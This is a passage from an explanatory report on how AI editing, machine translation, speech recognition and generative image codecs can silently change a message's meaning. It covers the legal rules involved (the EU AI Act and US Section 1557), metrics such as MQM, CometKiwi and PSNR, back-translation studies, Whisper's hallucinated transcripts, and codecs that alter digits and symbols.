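Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, pictures, sound and video so that software can recognize them as artificial. It exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing, or do not substantially alter the user's input or its semantics. Correcting Ana's spelling is clearly exempt, but turning a post against abortion into a pro-choice one clearly alters the semantics.

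Cases in between are harder to judge because the Act gives no scale for deciding whether dropping "perhaps" or moving a stance score from 0.70 to 0.97 is a substantial change. A provider relying on this part of the exemption would need a way to measure changes in meaning, with the difficulties described above. The two grounds are also alternatives, so under a literal reading a grammar tool might qualify as standard editing even when it occasionally reverses a writer's reason.

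These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Recent amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the August date, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by the law firm Cobalt. The latest version of Tsirtsis and colleagues' paper still describes the Act as "not yet in force". This is out of date, but it doesn't affect their legal argument, which is about what the rules cover.

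They argue that EU law doesn't cover the shifts they found. The AI Act's strict rules on influencing elections apply only to systems intended for that purpose, and a tool for improving posts isn't. The duty to disclose AI-generated text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Providers of the largest models must also assess systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that slanted edits would count as one.

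The argument is less certain for the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that courts might not count biased editing as one of these effects, partly because nobody has yet shown that it changes opinions or votes. Better evidence could therefore bring biased editing under the existing law.

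Marking messages as AI-assisted would be of limited help. The roofer could learn from a mark on Ana's message that AI had helped write it, but not that she had said in her draft that she was unhappy with the repair.

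## How can a mistranslation be caught by someone who does not know the language?

On 15 July 2025 Siddaramaiah, then chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted on Instagram in Kannada, the state's official language, that he had paid his respects to the late actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's automatic English translation reported his death instead. *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death* (Orie, CNN) quotes its opening words: "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." In Kannada, a description such as "who passed away yesterday" comes before the person it describes, so the words about her death probably followed his name, and the translation attached them to him.

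His media adviser emailed Meta on 16 July, according to PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025). The adviser called Meta's translations from Kannada "frequently inaccurate and, in some cases, grossly misleading" and asked the company to suspend them until they were reliable. The adviser also warned that many users might not realize they were reading a machine translation. On 17 July Meta apologized and said it had fixed "an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation".

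The new version no longer described the chief minister as dead, but it wrongly had the dead actress paying respects. BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* gives the English text that appeared a day later, in which the actress "who passed away yesterday, paid his last respects".

Both versions were garbled enough to make an English reader suspicious, but an earlier error on Instagram produced fluent English. In October 2023, 404 Media reported that the app's translations had added the word "terrorist" to the profiles of some users who described themselves as Palestinian. One profile was translated as "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". Meta apologized in nearly the same words, and six days later it still hadn't explained the cause.

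The sender and receiver of a translated message need a way to check it without knowing each other's language. A receiver who can't read Kannada can't compare the translation with the original, as they could with a summary, and a sender who writes only Kannada can't check the English.

### Which errors do the most harm

A translation can reverse a message by changing one small word. A 2021 competition on detecting critical translation errors included reversed negation, wrong names, wrong numbers, toxic language and health risks among the kinds to look for. Meta's Kannada errors are of another kind, in which the translation mixes up who did what.

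Professional annotators commonly record errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They mark each error, give it a category such as mistranslation or omission, and grade its severity. Freitag and colleagues (2021) set the weights that much of the research uses. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A passage too bad to count as a translation adds 25. Lower totals are better. Other versions of MQM add a "critical" grade for dangerous errors, usually worth 25 points.

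Suppose a clinic sends this message to a patient who reads only Spanish: "Do not take more than 2 tablets a day. Dr Lee will call you on Friday." The table scores five possible translations, with their meaning given in English:

| What the Spanish version tells the patient | Errors | Freitag weights | With a critical grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right message, clumsily worded | six minor | 6 | 6 |
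| "Take more than 2 tablets a day" | lost negation | 5 | 25 |
| "Do not take more than 12 tablets a day" | wrong number | 5 | 25 |
| "You will call Dr Lee on Friday" | swapped roles | 5 | 5 |
| "Dr Lewis will call you on Friday" | wrong name | 5 | 5 |

Under the Freitag weights, the clumsy version gets the worst score, although it is the only one that gives the patient the right information. The critical grade corrects this for the tablets, but the annotator then has to judge what the patient might do. If the patient and Dr Lee each wait for the other to call, the swapped roles could be critical too.

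### Scoring a translation without a reference

Many automatic metrics compare a machine translation with a human one. A message that has just been sent has no human translation yet, so a live check has to work from only the source and the machine's output. Researchers call this quality estimation.

CometKiwi, from 2022, builds on a language model already trained on text in about a hundred languages. Its developers trained it further on many past translations and their sources to predict the scores human raters had given. xCOMET, from 2023, was also trained on MQM annotations. It gives an overall score and flags words as minor, major or critical errors. Google's MetricX predicts an MQM-style penalty between 0 and 25. Its developers added artificial bad translations to the training data, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because human-rated data contains few examples of such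 errors.

Marking suspected errors in a translation shows a bilingual reviewer where to look. It is less useful to a patient's doctor who doesn't know Spanish, because the doctor learns which word is doubtful but not what it means.

Training on human scores also has a weakness when severe errors are rare. Suppose the quality of ordinary translations varies with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. In 1% of translations, a reversed meaning lowers the true score by a further 65 points. A model that predicts the ordinary variation perfectly but misses every reversal would still have this correlation with the true scores:

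100 / (10 × √(100 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 65²)) ≈ 0.84

This model would never warn the patient about the tablets, despite its high correlation of 0.84. Tests that count severe errors separately are therefore more informative. *How Small Can You Go?* describes one such test, in which models with under two billion parameters check English-to-German translations for errors that change the meaning. Models of that size could run on a phone, so a private message wouldn't have to leave it.

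The main public comparison of these methods takes place at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but did worse at scoring individual passages than older metrics that compare the output with a human translation. Someone checking a single message needs a score for that passage but has no human translation to compare it with, so they can't use the metrics that did better.

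Lavie and colleagues also found that systems still struggled to locate errors accurately and to balance catching errors against raising false alarms. Even with quality indicators, systems had trouble correcting a translation automatically with minimal changes, so a repair could disturb parts that were already right.

The official findings of the 2026 WMT machine translation conference are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", according to the reference list of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models. That is encouraging for checks that run on a user's own device, but a compact model can compete with larger evaluators and still be unreliable at catching rare reversals of meaning.

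One of the 2026 tasks was close to what a messaging app needs. Systems had to separate passages with no errors from those with at least one, and the organizers ranked them by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of bad passages flagged, FN the number of bad passages missed, FP the number of good passages flagged and TN the number of good passages passed. Guessing gives an MCC of about 0, and a perfect system gets 1. The check in the earlier example that caught 40 of 50 altered messages had a balanced accuracy of 85% but an MCC of 0.45, because most of its flags were wrong.

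Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a deliberately simple entry for this task. They prompted GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, to score each translation without naming errors or justifying the score. During development, they discarded prompts that did no better than CometKiwi and xCOMET at separating good translations from bad ones. Producing a bare score takes little enough compute to do for every message, but the score doesn't identify what the user should ask about.

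Turning a score into a warning requires a threshold, and the threshold that worked best on last year's data may be wrong for this year's. Garland and Berger therefore preferred systems whose MCC stayed nearly constant when the threshold moved, even if another system's highest MCC was slightly better. This makes sense for a messaging app too, since users' messages will differ from the data used to set the threshold.

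### Languages with little data

The threshold problem is worse across languages, because the same score can reflect different translation quality in German and in Kannada. In *XQ-MEval*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose aligning the distributions of scores across languages, which they found makes comparisons fairer. Without this kind of adjustment, an app with one threshold would warn too often in some languages and too rarely in others. But rescaling won't help if a model can't tell good Kannada translations from bad ones.

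*Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such weaknesses by running nine reference-free evaluators on professional translations in 41,412 directions, covering every ordered pair among 204 languages. Since professionals translated all of the text, a persistently low score in one direction is more likely to reflect a weak evaluator than weak translations. The study can't test whether the evaluators catch bad translations, because its data contains few.

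Test data with known errors is hard to make for a language few people speak. Garland and Berger wanted to test their system on translations from English to Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, but neither of them speaks it. They took 2,000 translated passages, treated half as correct, and damaged the rest with random punctuation errors, omissions, extra words and pieces of the English source. They acknowledge that this is far from real test data. Leftover English is easy to spot, and they didn't deliberately add errors that drop a negation or swap who did what to whom.

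The people building the checker couldn't read the translations it was scoring, so they were in much the same position as its users. They also couldn't tell whether newer models handled languages such as Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian better, so they submitted one version that used GPT-5.4 throughout and another that switched to a newer model for those three languages.

A language can have many speakers and still be translated badly. In the early 2010s, about 45 million people spoke Kannada as a first language and another 15 million as a second. Lavie and colleagues found that working reliably across diverse languages was still a major challenge in all three of the 2025 tasks.

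A quality score can also become less useful as a check when the translation service uses it to choose a translation. Some services generate several translations and deliver the one that a quality estimation model rates highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour systems that do this. If the model overlooks lost negations, the service may deliver a translation that leaves out a "not", and checking it again with the same model won't reveal the error. A separate check needs a different model, preferably one with different weaknesses.

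### Translating the message back

Most people who try to check a translation themselves put it through the translator again in the other direction and compare the result with what they wrote. This is a round trip. It needs no knowledge of the other language, but it tests two translations at once:

| | Return translation correct | Return translation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Outward translation correct** | The message comes back unchanged | The sender sees an error that isn't there |
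| **Outward translation wrong** | The sender sees the error | The sender may see a perfect message |

Translating a message back into the sender's language can hide an error by reversing it. Suppose an English message puts the damage from a storm at 2 billion dollars, and the Spanish version for a reader in Spain gives "2 billones". In Spain a *billón* is a million million, so the figure is a thousand times too high. If the return translation turns *billones* into "billion", the sender gets back exactly the original sentence.

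Translating the message back can also introduce an error. Ana writes to a clinic in Madrid, "I have a cold", and the translator correctly produces "Estoy constipada". It then mistranslates *constipada* as its English lookalike, and Ana reads "I'm constipated". If she rewrites her message to get a better result, she may replace a correct translation with a worse one.

A message can survive translation into Spanish and back even if no Spanish speaker could read the translation. For example, a translator could replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, then reverse the process on the way back. A successful round trip shows that the return translator could recover the message, but the sender needs to know what a human reader would understand.

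Using one system to translate both ways makes this problem more likely, because it may have learned the same false match between two words in both directions. Using a different system to translate back should help, though unrelated models can share mistakes, as the tests of LLM judges showed. Translating the message through several more languages would add errors without helping to identify the one in the delivered version.

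People rely on back-translation more than the evidence justifies. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) notes that users and researchers have depended heavily on it, although it remained unclear when it helps people judge a translation correctly. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people wrote English text for translation into Czech or Estonian. Seeing the back-translation made them more confident in the result but didn't improve it. That confidence may lead a sender to skip a follow-up question that would have revealed an error.

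In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), 73 people who spoke only English decided whether each of 20 machine translations into Spanish was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They decided once without help and again after seeing one kind of feedback. Back-translation helped them rely on good translations and reject bad ones significantly more than highlighting suspected errors did.

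A table of questions and answers about the message did better than both methods that pointed out problems, and participants rated it best for helpfulness, trust and mental effort. For the clinic's message, the table might include the question of how many tablets the patient may take, with the answers from the source and the translation. The user can easily compare numbers and roles without having to notice a small difference between two long sentences.

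Explicit feedback led participants to change their decisions more often, but it also caused more changes from right to wrong. They were apparently following the warnings without being able to judge them, which limits the value of word-level error detection for people who don't know the language.

These results come from a hypothetical decision in one language pair. Spanish is also one of the languages machine translators handle best, so a back-translation from Kannada or Northern Sámi may mislead people more often. The two studies of back-translation also measured different outcomes, and a sender can get better at deciding whether to share a translation without getting better at improving it.

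Without feedback, people tend to judge a translation by how well it reads. In the pilot study *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), participants rated how much they trusted each of a series of machine translations, then rated their trust again after seeing a human translation of the same text. Clumsy translations lowered their trust sharply, while fluent but misleading ones lowered it much less. Bad grammar was often a sign of a bad machine translation at that time, but it is a less useful clue now that most systems write fluently.

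### When the message is spoken

A traditional live translation system turns speech into text, translates the text, and reads the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. Each step can introduce an error that the next will treat as correct.

Suppose a pharmacist tells a patient to take fifteen drops, and the speech recognizer transcribes this as "fifty". The system correctly translates "fifty" as *cincuenta*, and the synthetic voice pronounces it clearly. A quality estimation model would rate the translation as good, because it compares the Spanish with the recognized text, not with what the pharmacist said. Showing the pharmacist that text would expose the error, even if the pharmacist knows no Spanish. Catching an error in the translation would still require one of the other checks.

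Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of words the system replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. Like the Freitag weights, this measure does not account for the consequences of an error, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "well".

A speech recognizer can also invent text that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's widely used recognizer, Whisper, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that had no basis in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about people. When one speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

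The inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, whose speech has longer pauses. Whisper generates its transcript word by word, as a language model does, and may fill a silence with likely text. The researchers found many of the inventions by transcribing the same audio twice and checking the differences by ear. A platform could run the same test, but it would miss any invention that was identical in both transcripts.

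Those transcripts date from 2023. In March 2025, OpenAI released recognizers with lower word error rates than Whisper, and developers commonly remove silences before recognition starts. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) traced over three quarters of the text that one Whisper model invented from background noise to three of the 20 attention heads in its decoder. Attention heads are components that determine what information the model uses for each word. Retraining those three heads reduced this invented text by more than 80% and barely affected accuracy on real speech. The study covered only noise without speech, so it doesn't show what happens when someone pauses in the middle of a sentence.

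By the end of 2025, Google, Microsoft and Apple all offered live translation in calls. That November, Google described a system that converts speech directly into speech in the other language, in a voice like the speaker's and with a delay of about two seconds. Direct conversion avoids carrying a transcription error into the translation, but it also leaves no transcript in which the pharmacist could spot "fifty". To produce one, the service would have to run a separate speech recognizer, which might transcribe the word correctly even when the translator got it wrong.

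Translation is harder when it is done live. In Kannada, the negation usually comes at the end of the clause, after the verb. A system translating into English has to either guess whether the sentence is negative before the clause ends, or wait and fall further behind. If it guesses wrong, it needs to correct itself aloud, as the rules for US court interpreters require.

A copied voice makes these errors harder to notice because listeners use hesitation and emphasis to judge how sure a speaker is, and the synthetic voice may sound certain about a word that the recognizer barely picked up. A call lets the patient repeat the dose before hanging up, which is an advantage over written messages. But that reply goes through the same system in the other direction, so it has the weaknesses of any round-trip translation. The patient can avoid them by holding up fingers or typing the number.

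Health care companies are also combining machine and human interpreting. Pennic (2026), in *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models*, reports that an October 2026 acquisition joined an AI interpreting service with a network of human interpreters covering more than 250 languages. Such a service must still have a way to detect when a human interpreter is needed. It can't rely only on the patient or doctor to ask for one, because they may not realize that anything has gone wrong.

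### When US law requires a human translator

US law requires someone who knows both languages to check some medical messages. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care. Its rules apply to nearly all entities in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy organization.

The regulation, which eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* reproduces, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of these cases:

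- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The clinic's message about tablets clearly qualifies, because a dose must be translated accurately. A note about parking probably doesn't. The clinic has to decide from the source message, before anyone knows whether the translation contains an error, so the decision doesn't depend on an automatic score that may miss a lost "not".

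The regulation sets no deadline for the review. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained the language rules to providers in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). A law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, says that translators must review critical documents "as soon as practicable". If a clinic sends the translation first and has it reviewed later, the patient may already have taken the wrong dose.

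The review requirement covers written translation. When the rules call for spoken interpretation, the regulation requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter, though patients may decline one. Offering only an AI interpreter wouldn't meet this duty, because a human can't review live machine interpreting before the patient hears it.

The review requirement remains in force, and the official text still contained it on 20 July 2026. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the same rules, but only those that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. In June 2026 HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination, which are the legal basis for language access.

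A few days later, HHS (2026) announced a change to related rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, ending liability for practices that disadvantage people of one national origin but aren't meant to discriminate. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change took effect immediately and without public comment. The Section 1557 requirement didn't change, but people lost one way to challenge poor language services, since a clinic that sends an unchecked translation rarely means to discriminate.

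## What do generative codecs invent, and why does it look real?

A picture can change between sender and receiver without anyone asking for it, because phones and websites compress nearly every picture they send. They do this with a codec, which consists of an encoder that shrinks the file on the sender's side and a decoder that rebuilds the picture on the receiver's side. Lossy codecs discard part of the picture to save space, and a generative codec fills the gaps with plausible detail.

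### From JPEG to generative decoders

An ordinary JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a set number and rounds the result. If a fine pattern has a strength of 13 and the divisor is 40, the encoder stores 0 and the pattern is lost. This rounding, called quantization, causes most of the loss. Entropy coding then stores the rounded numbers without further loss, using short codes for common values. The decoder reverses these steps without using any knowledge of what digits or faces look like, so heavy compression produces blocks and smears that let viewers see the picture is degraded.

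A neural codec has the same stages, but trained networks replace most of the fixed rules. The encoder network turns the picture into a latent, a compact list of numbers, and rounds the numbers. To pack the latent tightly, the encoder and decoder need the same estimate of how likely each value is. This estimate depends on the picture, so the encoder also sends a second, much smaller latent that a network uses to compute it. The decoder network then rebuilds the picture. Developers train the networks together to keep both the file size and the difference from the original small.

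HiFiC, a codec from 2020, adds realism as a training goal. Another network learns to distinguish decoded pictures from real ones, and the decoder learns to produce pictures which that network classifies as real. The codec CDC instead uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the latent. Hofer and Böhme explain that the more weight developers give to perceptual quality in training, the more the decoder can depart from the source and make up details.

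JPEG AI, published in February 2025, is the first international standard for a neural codec. It offers three decoder networks for the same file, which trade quality against computing effort (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*). Two people who open the same file on different phones may therefore see slightly different pictures.

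### Why realism costs accuracy

Suppose a pixel is either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the bits that reach the decoder leave a 60% chance that it was 1 and a 40% chance that it was 0. The decoder has to show something, and the table compares three options. The last column gives the chance that an ideal observer, shown either a real pixel of this kind or a decoded one, could tell which it was.

| The decoder shows | Average squared error | Observer is right |
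|---|---|---|
| 0.6 every time | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 | 100% |
| 1 every time | 0.4 × 1² = 0.40 | 70% |
| 1 with 60% probability, otherwise 0 | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 | 50% |

The value 0.6 has the lowest error, but it is a grey that no original pixel has. The random draw has twice the error, yet it looks exactly like a real pixel, and nothing shows that it is a guess. In a whole picture, the lowest-error choice gives a blur between a 6 and an 8, while the random draw gives a crisp 6 or a crisp 8.

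The second option is also crisp, but it turns every uncertain pixel white, which wipes out texture. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) shows the same effect with noisy pictures of handwritten digits, each restored by choosing the most probable original. Only one in eleven originals was blank, but as the noise increased, more of the restored pictures came out blank.

Distortion, like Shannon's measure of fidelity, is an average difference from the original, calculated with any function one likes. Perceptual quality is how closely the distribution of restored pictures matches that of real ones. If d is the total variation distance between the two distributions, an ideal observer is right with probability

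½ + d/2

which gives the last column of the table. Blau and Michaeli proved that when the original can't be recovered exactly, some combinations of low distortion and high realism are out of reach for any method. Near that limit, improving one makes the other worse. A distortion measure may happen to avoid the conflict for one kind of picture and damage, but some arbitrarily small change in the conditions brings it back. Better measures therefore won't remove the problem, a hope that *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) considers and rejects for the same reason.

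Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added the number of bits. Their rate-distortion-perception function is

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Here X is the source, X̂ the decoded version, and I the information that one carries about the other. D is the distortion allowed and P the departure from realism allowed. Demanding more realism costs extra bits, extra distortion or both, and the cost is greatest when bits are few. For squared error, they also proved a ceiling:

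R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞)

In words, perfect realism never has to cost more than a doubling of the squared error at the same bitrate.

The pixel reaches that ceiling, but not every codec has to. Chen and Khisti (2026) report in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* that the error exactly doubles when the whole sequence of values must look real and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. The error can be much lower if each value only has to follow the right distribution individually. For values that follow a bell curve, their formula then gives 7% more error at one bit per value.

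A decoder can also output a value halfway between the first and third options, which would be 0.8 or 0.3, with an error of 0.30. All these options use the same received bits, so an app could in principle decode a picture several times with different random draws and mark where the results disagree.

Blau and Michaeli's bound limits what realism has to cost. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved a minimum cost, using the spread of the errors instead of their average size. If Y is what the decoder receives, the inherent uncertainty of the problem is

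N(X | Y) = e^(2h(X|Y)/n) / (2πe)

where h(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in the picture once Y is known and n is the number of values in it. Cohen and colleagues showed that perfect realism at least doubles this uncertainty. For large pictures, the increase is steep, so a small gain in realism near the top can cost a lot of certainty. In their experiments on enlarging pictures and filling in missing parts, the methods with the most realistic results also hallucinated more.

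Their standard of realism is stricter, because decoded pictures have to match the real pictures that fit each particular Y. A decoder that met this standard would defeat any check made without the source. Its guesses would still be wrong as often as expected given the uncertainty, but an examiner with both the decoded picture and the transmitted bits would have only a 50% chance of telling the picture from an original. Actual decoders fall short of this standard, so forensic methods still have something to detect.

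### A changed number and a missing cross

One of Hofer and Böhme's test photographs contained the number 2264-7668 in a small detail. They compressed the photo from 4.1 MB to 159 kB with HiFiC, and the decoded picture clearly showed 2254-7664. Google's text recognition software read the same wrong number. In an ordinary 158 kB JPEG, the digits were so hard to read that a viewer would be unlikely to rely on them.

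Hofer and Böhme ran five neural codecs on three standard sets of test photos and inspected 552 images by eye. They found miscompressions, their term for changes of meaning caused by lossy compression, with all five. They then concentrated on HiFiC and CDC, whose pictures looked the most authentic, and sorted the errors by what had happened to the signal:

| Category | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
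| Amplitude | brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail | brake lights that no longer look lit; a church tower without its cross; a park without its visitors |
| Geometry | position, direction or proportions | a face in profile whose nose and chin point another way; a leaf that looks like a crack in the floor |
| Shape | outlines | an 8 on a camera lens that becomes a 6; arrow-shaped traffic lights that become round |

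A separate flag marks errors that affect symbols, such as digits, signs, watch hands or religious jewellery. A small change in the signal can completely change a symbol's meaning, whereas the leaf probably matters to nobody. For example, a round green light usually lets drivers go in any direction, but a green arrow doesn't.

Most of the errors were in small details. Photos of one large object against a plain background had fewer errors. CDC was more likely to destroy text visibly, which is safer than changing it. Otherwise the errors seemed unpredictable, and running CDC with different random noise didn't remove them.

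The figure of 552 images isn't an error rate, because Hofer and Böhme were collecting examples rather than measuring how often errors occur. Their test for a change of meaning is also subjective, because it relies on an observer's description. The University of Innsbruck's *Semantic Changes in Learned Image Compression (SCLIC)* describes a research project that aims to find out how widespread the errors are and what contributes to them. Hofer and Böhme (2025), in *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*, have since published a dataset of difficult cases that also covers codecs based on transformers, the type of network behind language models.

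Some evidence suggests that the changes often don't matter. In *Implications of Neural Compression to Scientific Images*, Cardenuto, Krinsky and colleagues tested whether neural compression made AI systems worse at answering questions about scientific images or at finding areas copied from one part of an image to another. They found no significant loss. But if compression alters one label in a chart, only questions about that label will get wrong answers, and the average score may hardly move.

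### A recognizable picture from 16 bits

Researchers usually test a codec only down to the lowest bitrate its developers intended. In *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested several generative codecs below that point. Besides the gradual loss of detail, objects became misshapen, important ones disappeared, and the scene stopped making sense while there were still bits left to use, a failure the researchers call semantic collapse.

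They trace it partly to the codecs' training goals. For one codec, they calculated the direction in which each goal would push the decoder. Two common goals, squared error and a learned similarity score called LPIPS, pushed it in mostly similar directions. But those directions were almost unrelated to the ones set by goals based on recognizing what is in the picture, and they conflicted more often at lower bitrates. A decoder could therefore improve its training score without getting any better at keeping a dog recognizable as a dog.

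Zhang and colleagues' own codec, RAE-CoD, avoids the collapse by working with the output of an image recognition network instead of pixels. In its most extreme form, it sends 16 bits for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, enough to choose among 65,536 possible messages. As the bitrate fell, an AI judge's scores for recognizability stayed between 86.7 and 87.2 out of 100, while its scores for consistency with the source dropped from 61.5 to 17.2. At 16 bits, decoding the same message again from different noise could produce a different object.

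Zhang and colleagues describe this gradual loss of consistency as the desired behaviour, and it is desirable for generating attractive pictures. For someone receiving a message, it is worse than a collapse, because they can tell that something went wrong from a misshapen dog but not from a perfect picture of a different dog. The scores come from a single judge model and small pictures, and the bitrates are far below normal. HiFiC used almost 1,900 times as many bits per pixel for the photo with the changed number.

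Image generators can also work as codecs without retraining. *Flux as a Codec* (Kimishima and Zhou, 2026) uses Flux, a model built to create pictures by removing noise in steps. Sender and receiver both run the model from the same random seed. At each step, the sender transmits just enough bits to steer the receiver's noisy picture towards the real one. The number of bits depends on how far the sender's version departs from the model's prediction, so details the model predicts well need almost none. If the sender stops early to save bits, the receiver's model generates the remaining detail without further information about the real picture.

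It can finish in the same two ways as with the single pixel. One large step gives the average of all the pictures that fit the received bits, which has the lowest squared error but isn't usually a realistic picture. Drawing a random sample at each step gives one realistic possibility. The difference matters most when there are few bits. Under the assumptions of Kimishima and Zhou's analysis, the first bits reduce the error in proportion to √R with a deterministic finish but only in proportion to R with sampling, where R is the number of bits.

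No model can predict a stranger's phone number. Eight random digits contain 8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 bits. A 16-bit message can't carry that much, so any clear number in the decoded picture would have to be partly invented. A codec that relies on prediction needs the fewest bits for ordinary content and the most for surprising details, which are often the reason someone sent the picture.

### Why quality scores miss a changed digit

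PSNR, the most traditional quality score, is squared error on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255, and a higher PSNR is better. Suppose compressing a photo of two million pixels gives an MSE of 50, and a changed digit makes another 200 pixels wrong by 100 levels each. The changed digit adds 200 × 100² / 2,000,000 = 1 to the MSE and lowers PSNR from 31.14 to 31.06 decibels, the same drop that slightly grainier grass would cause.

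LPIPS compares the pictures using the internal features of an image recognition network. It matches people's sense of similarity better than PSNR does, but it may still give little weight to an 8 that has become a 4, because the two digits have similar contrast and stroke width when both are crisp, and the digit is a tiny part of the picture.

A more basic limitation of realism scores such as FID is that they compare the statistics of a set of decoded pictures with those of a set of real ones, without pairing any picture with its source. Replacing an 8 with an equally realistic 4 therefore need not worsen the score. Blau and Michaeli point out that a decoder could ignore its input, show random natural photographs and still have perfect perceptual quality.

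The choice of score can therefore reverse a ranking. *Faithful Extreme Image Rescaling with SVD-Initialized Free Channel Mixing and Semantic Priors* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that shrink pictures by a factor of 16 and enlarge them again. On one test set, the method with the best PSNR, 24.80, had an FID of 126, where lower is better. The paper's own method had an FID of 13 but a PSNR of 21.97, which corresponds to about 1.9 times the squared error of the first method. This is close to the doubling in the theorem, though the theorem is about ideal decoders and these are two quite different systems.

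Automatic quality scores can also be too high for pictures with visible flaws. Jenadeleh and colleagues collected 96,200 comparisons from 459 people, who judged JPEG AI versions of five pictures. Most of the 15 automatic scores tested rated JPEG AI pictures too highly. CVVDP, the best score overall, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with people's judgments across six codecs but only 0.84 on JPEG AI pictures. The participants were judging visible distortion with the original available for comparison, so even they wouldn't necessarily have marked a picture down for a small change that reversed its meaning.

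### Reading the picture before and after

Text recognition can catch a changed number if it runs on both the source and the decoded picture. On the decoded picture alone, it would have just returned 2254-7664. Comparing that with the text in the source shows that two digits are wrong.

Captioning can do the same for objects, but less reliably. Hofer and Böhme asked ChatGPT to describe a part of the church photo before and after compression, and only the first description mentioned the cross. The method failed on a watch that displayed the time in the original but looked switched off after decoding, because ChatGPT described both versions the same way. Hofer and Böhme consider tools aimed at particular content, such as text recognition, more promising. The encoder could run a detector and give more bits to the areas it flags, though with JPEG AI the sender's device can't determine which of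 the three decoders the receiver will use.

*JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (2024) provides automatic detectors for three types of damage that neural codecs cause and older codecs cause less or not at all, along with 46,440 examples for testing and debugging. The detectors need both the original and the compressed image, so they are more useful to developers than to someone who has only received the picture.

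Developers can also build text recognition into training. *End-to-End Semantic Preservation in Text-Aware Image Compression Systems* (2025) trains a codec to keep text machine-readable and files small. In one example, this codec and an ordinary neural codec each reduced a whole picture to about 130 bytes. The recognizer got 3% of the characters right in the ordinary version and 100% in the text-aware one.

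The software got only 48% right in the uncompressed original, however, so the codec had made the text easier for it to read. That helps when the result is correct, but if a digit in the source is ambiguous, sharpening it makes a doubtful reading look certain.

Aczel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression*, vary how much detail a codec invents according to what the image shows. They collected 5,408 choices between a version trained only to minimize squared error and a sharper version with invented detail. People generally preferred no invention for text, small faces and straight lines but accepted it for textures such as grass, skin and cloth. Their codec predicts these preferences and adjusts the amount of invention in each part of the picture. Forty people compared its output with HiFiC's and as a group preferred it at all three bitrates. Varying invention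 this way is sensible for messages too, since blurred text at least prompts the receiver to ask. But the codec follows viewers' preferences, and a viewer may not mind an invented texture that hides a crack in Ana's roof.

### Traces of neural compression

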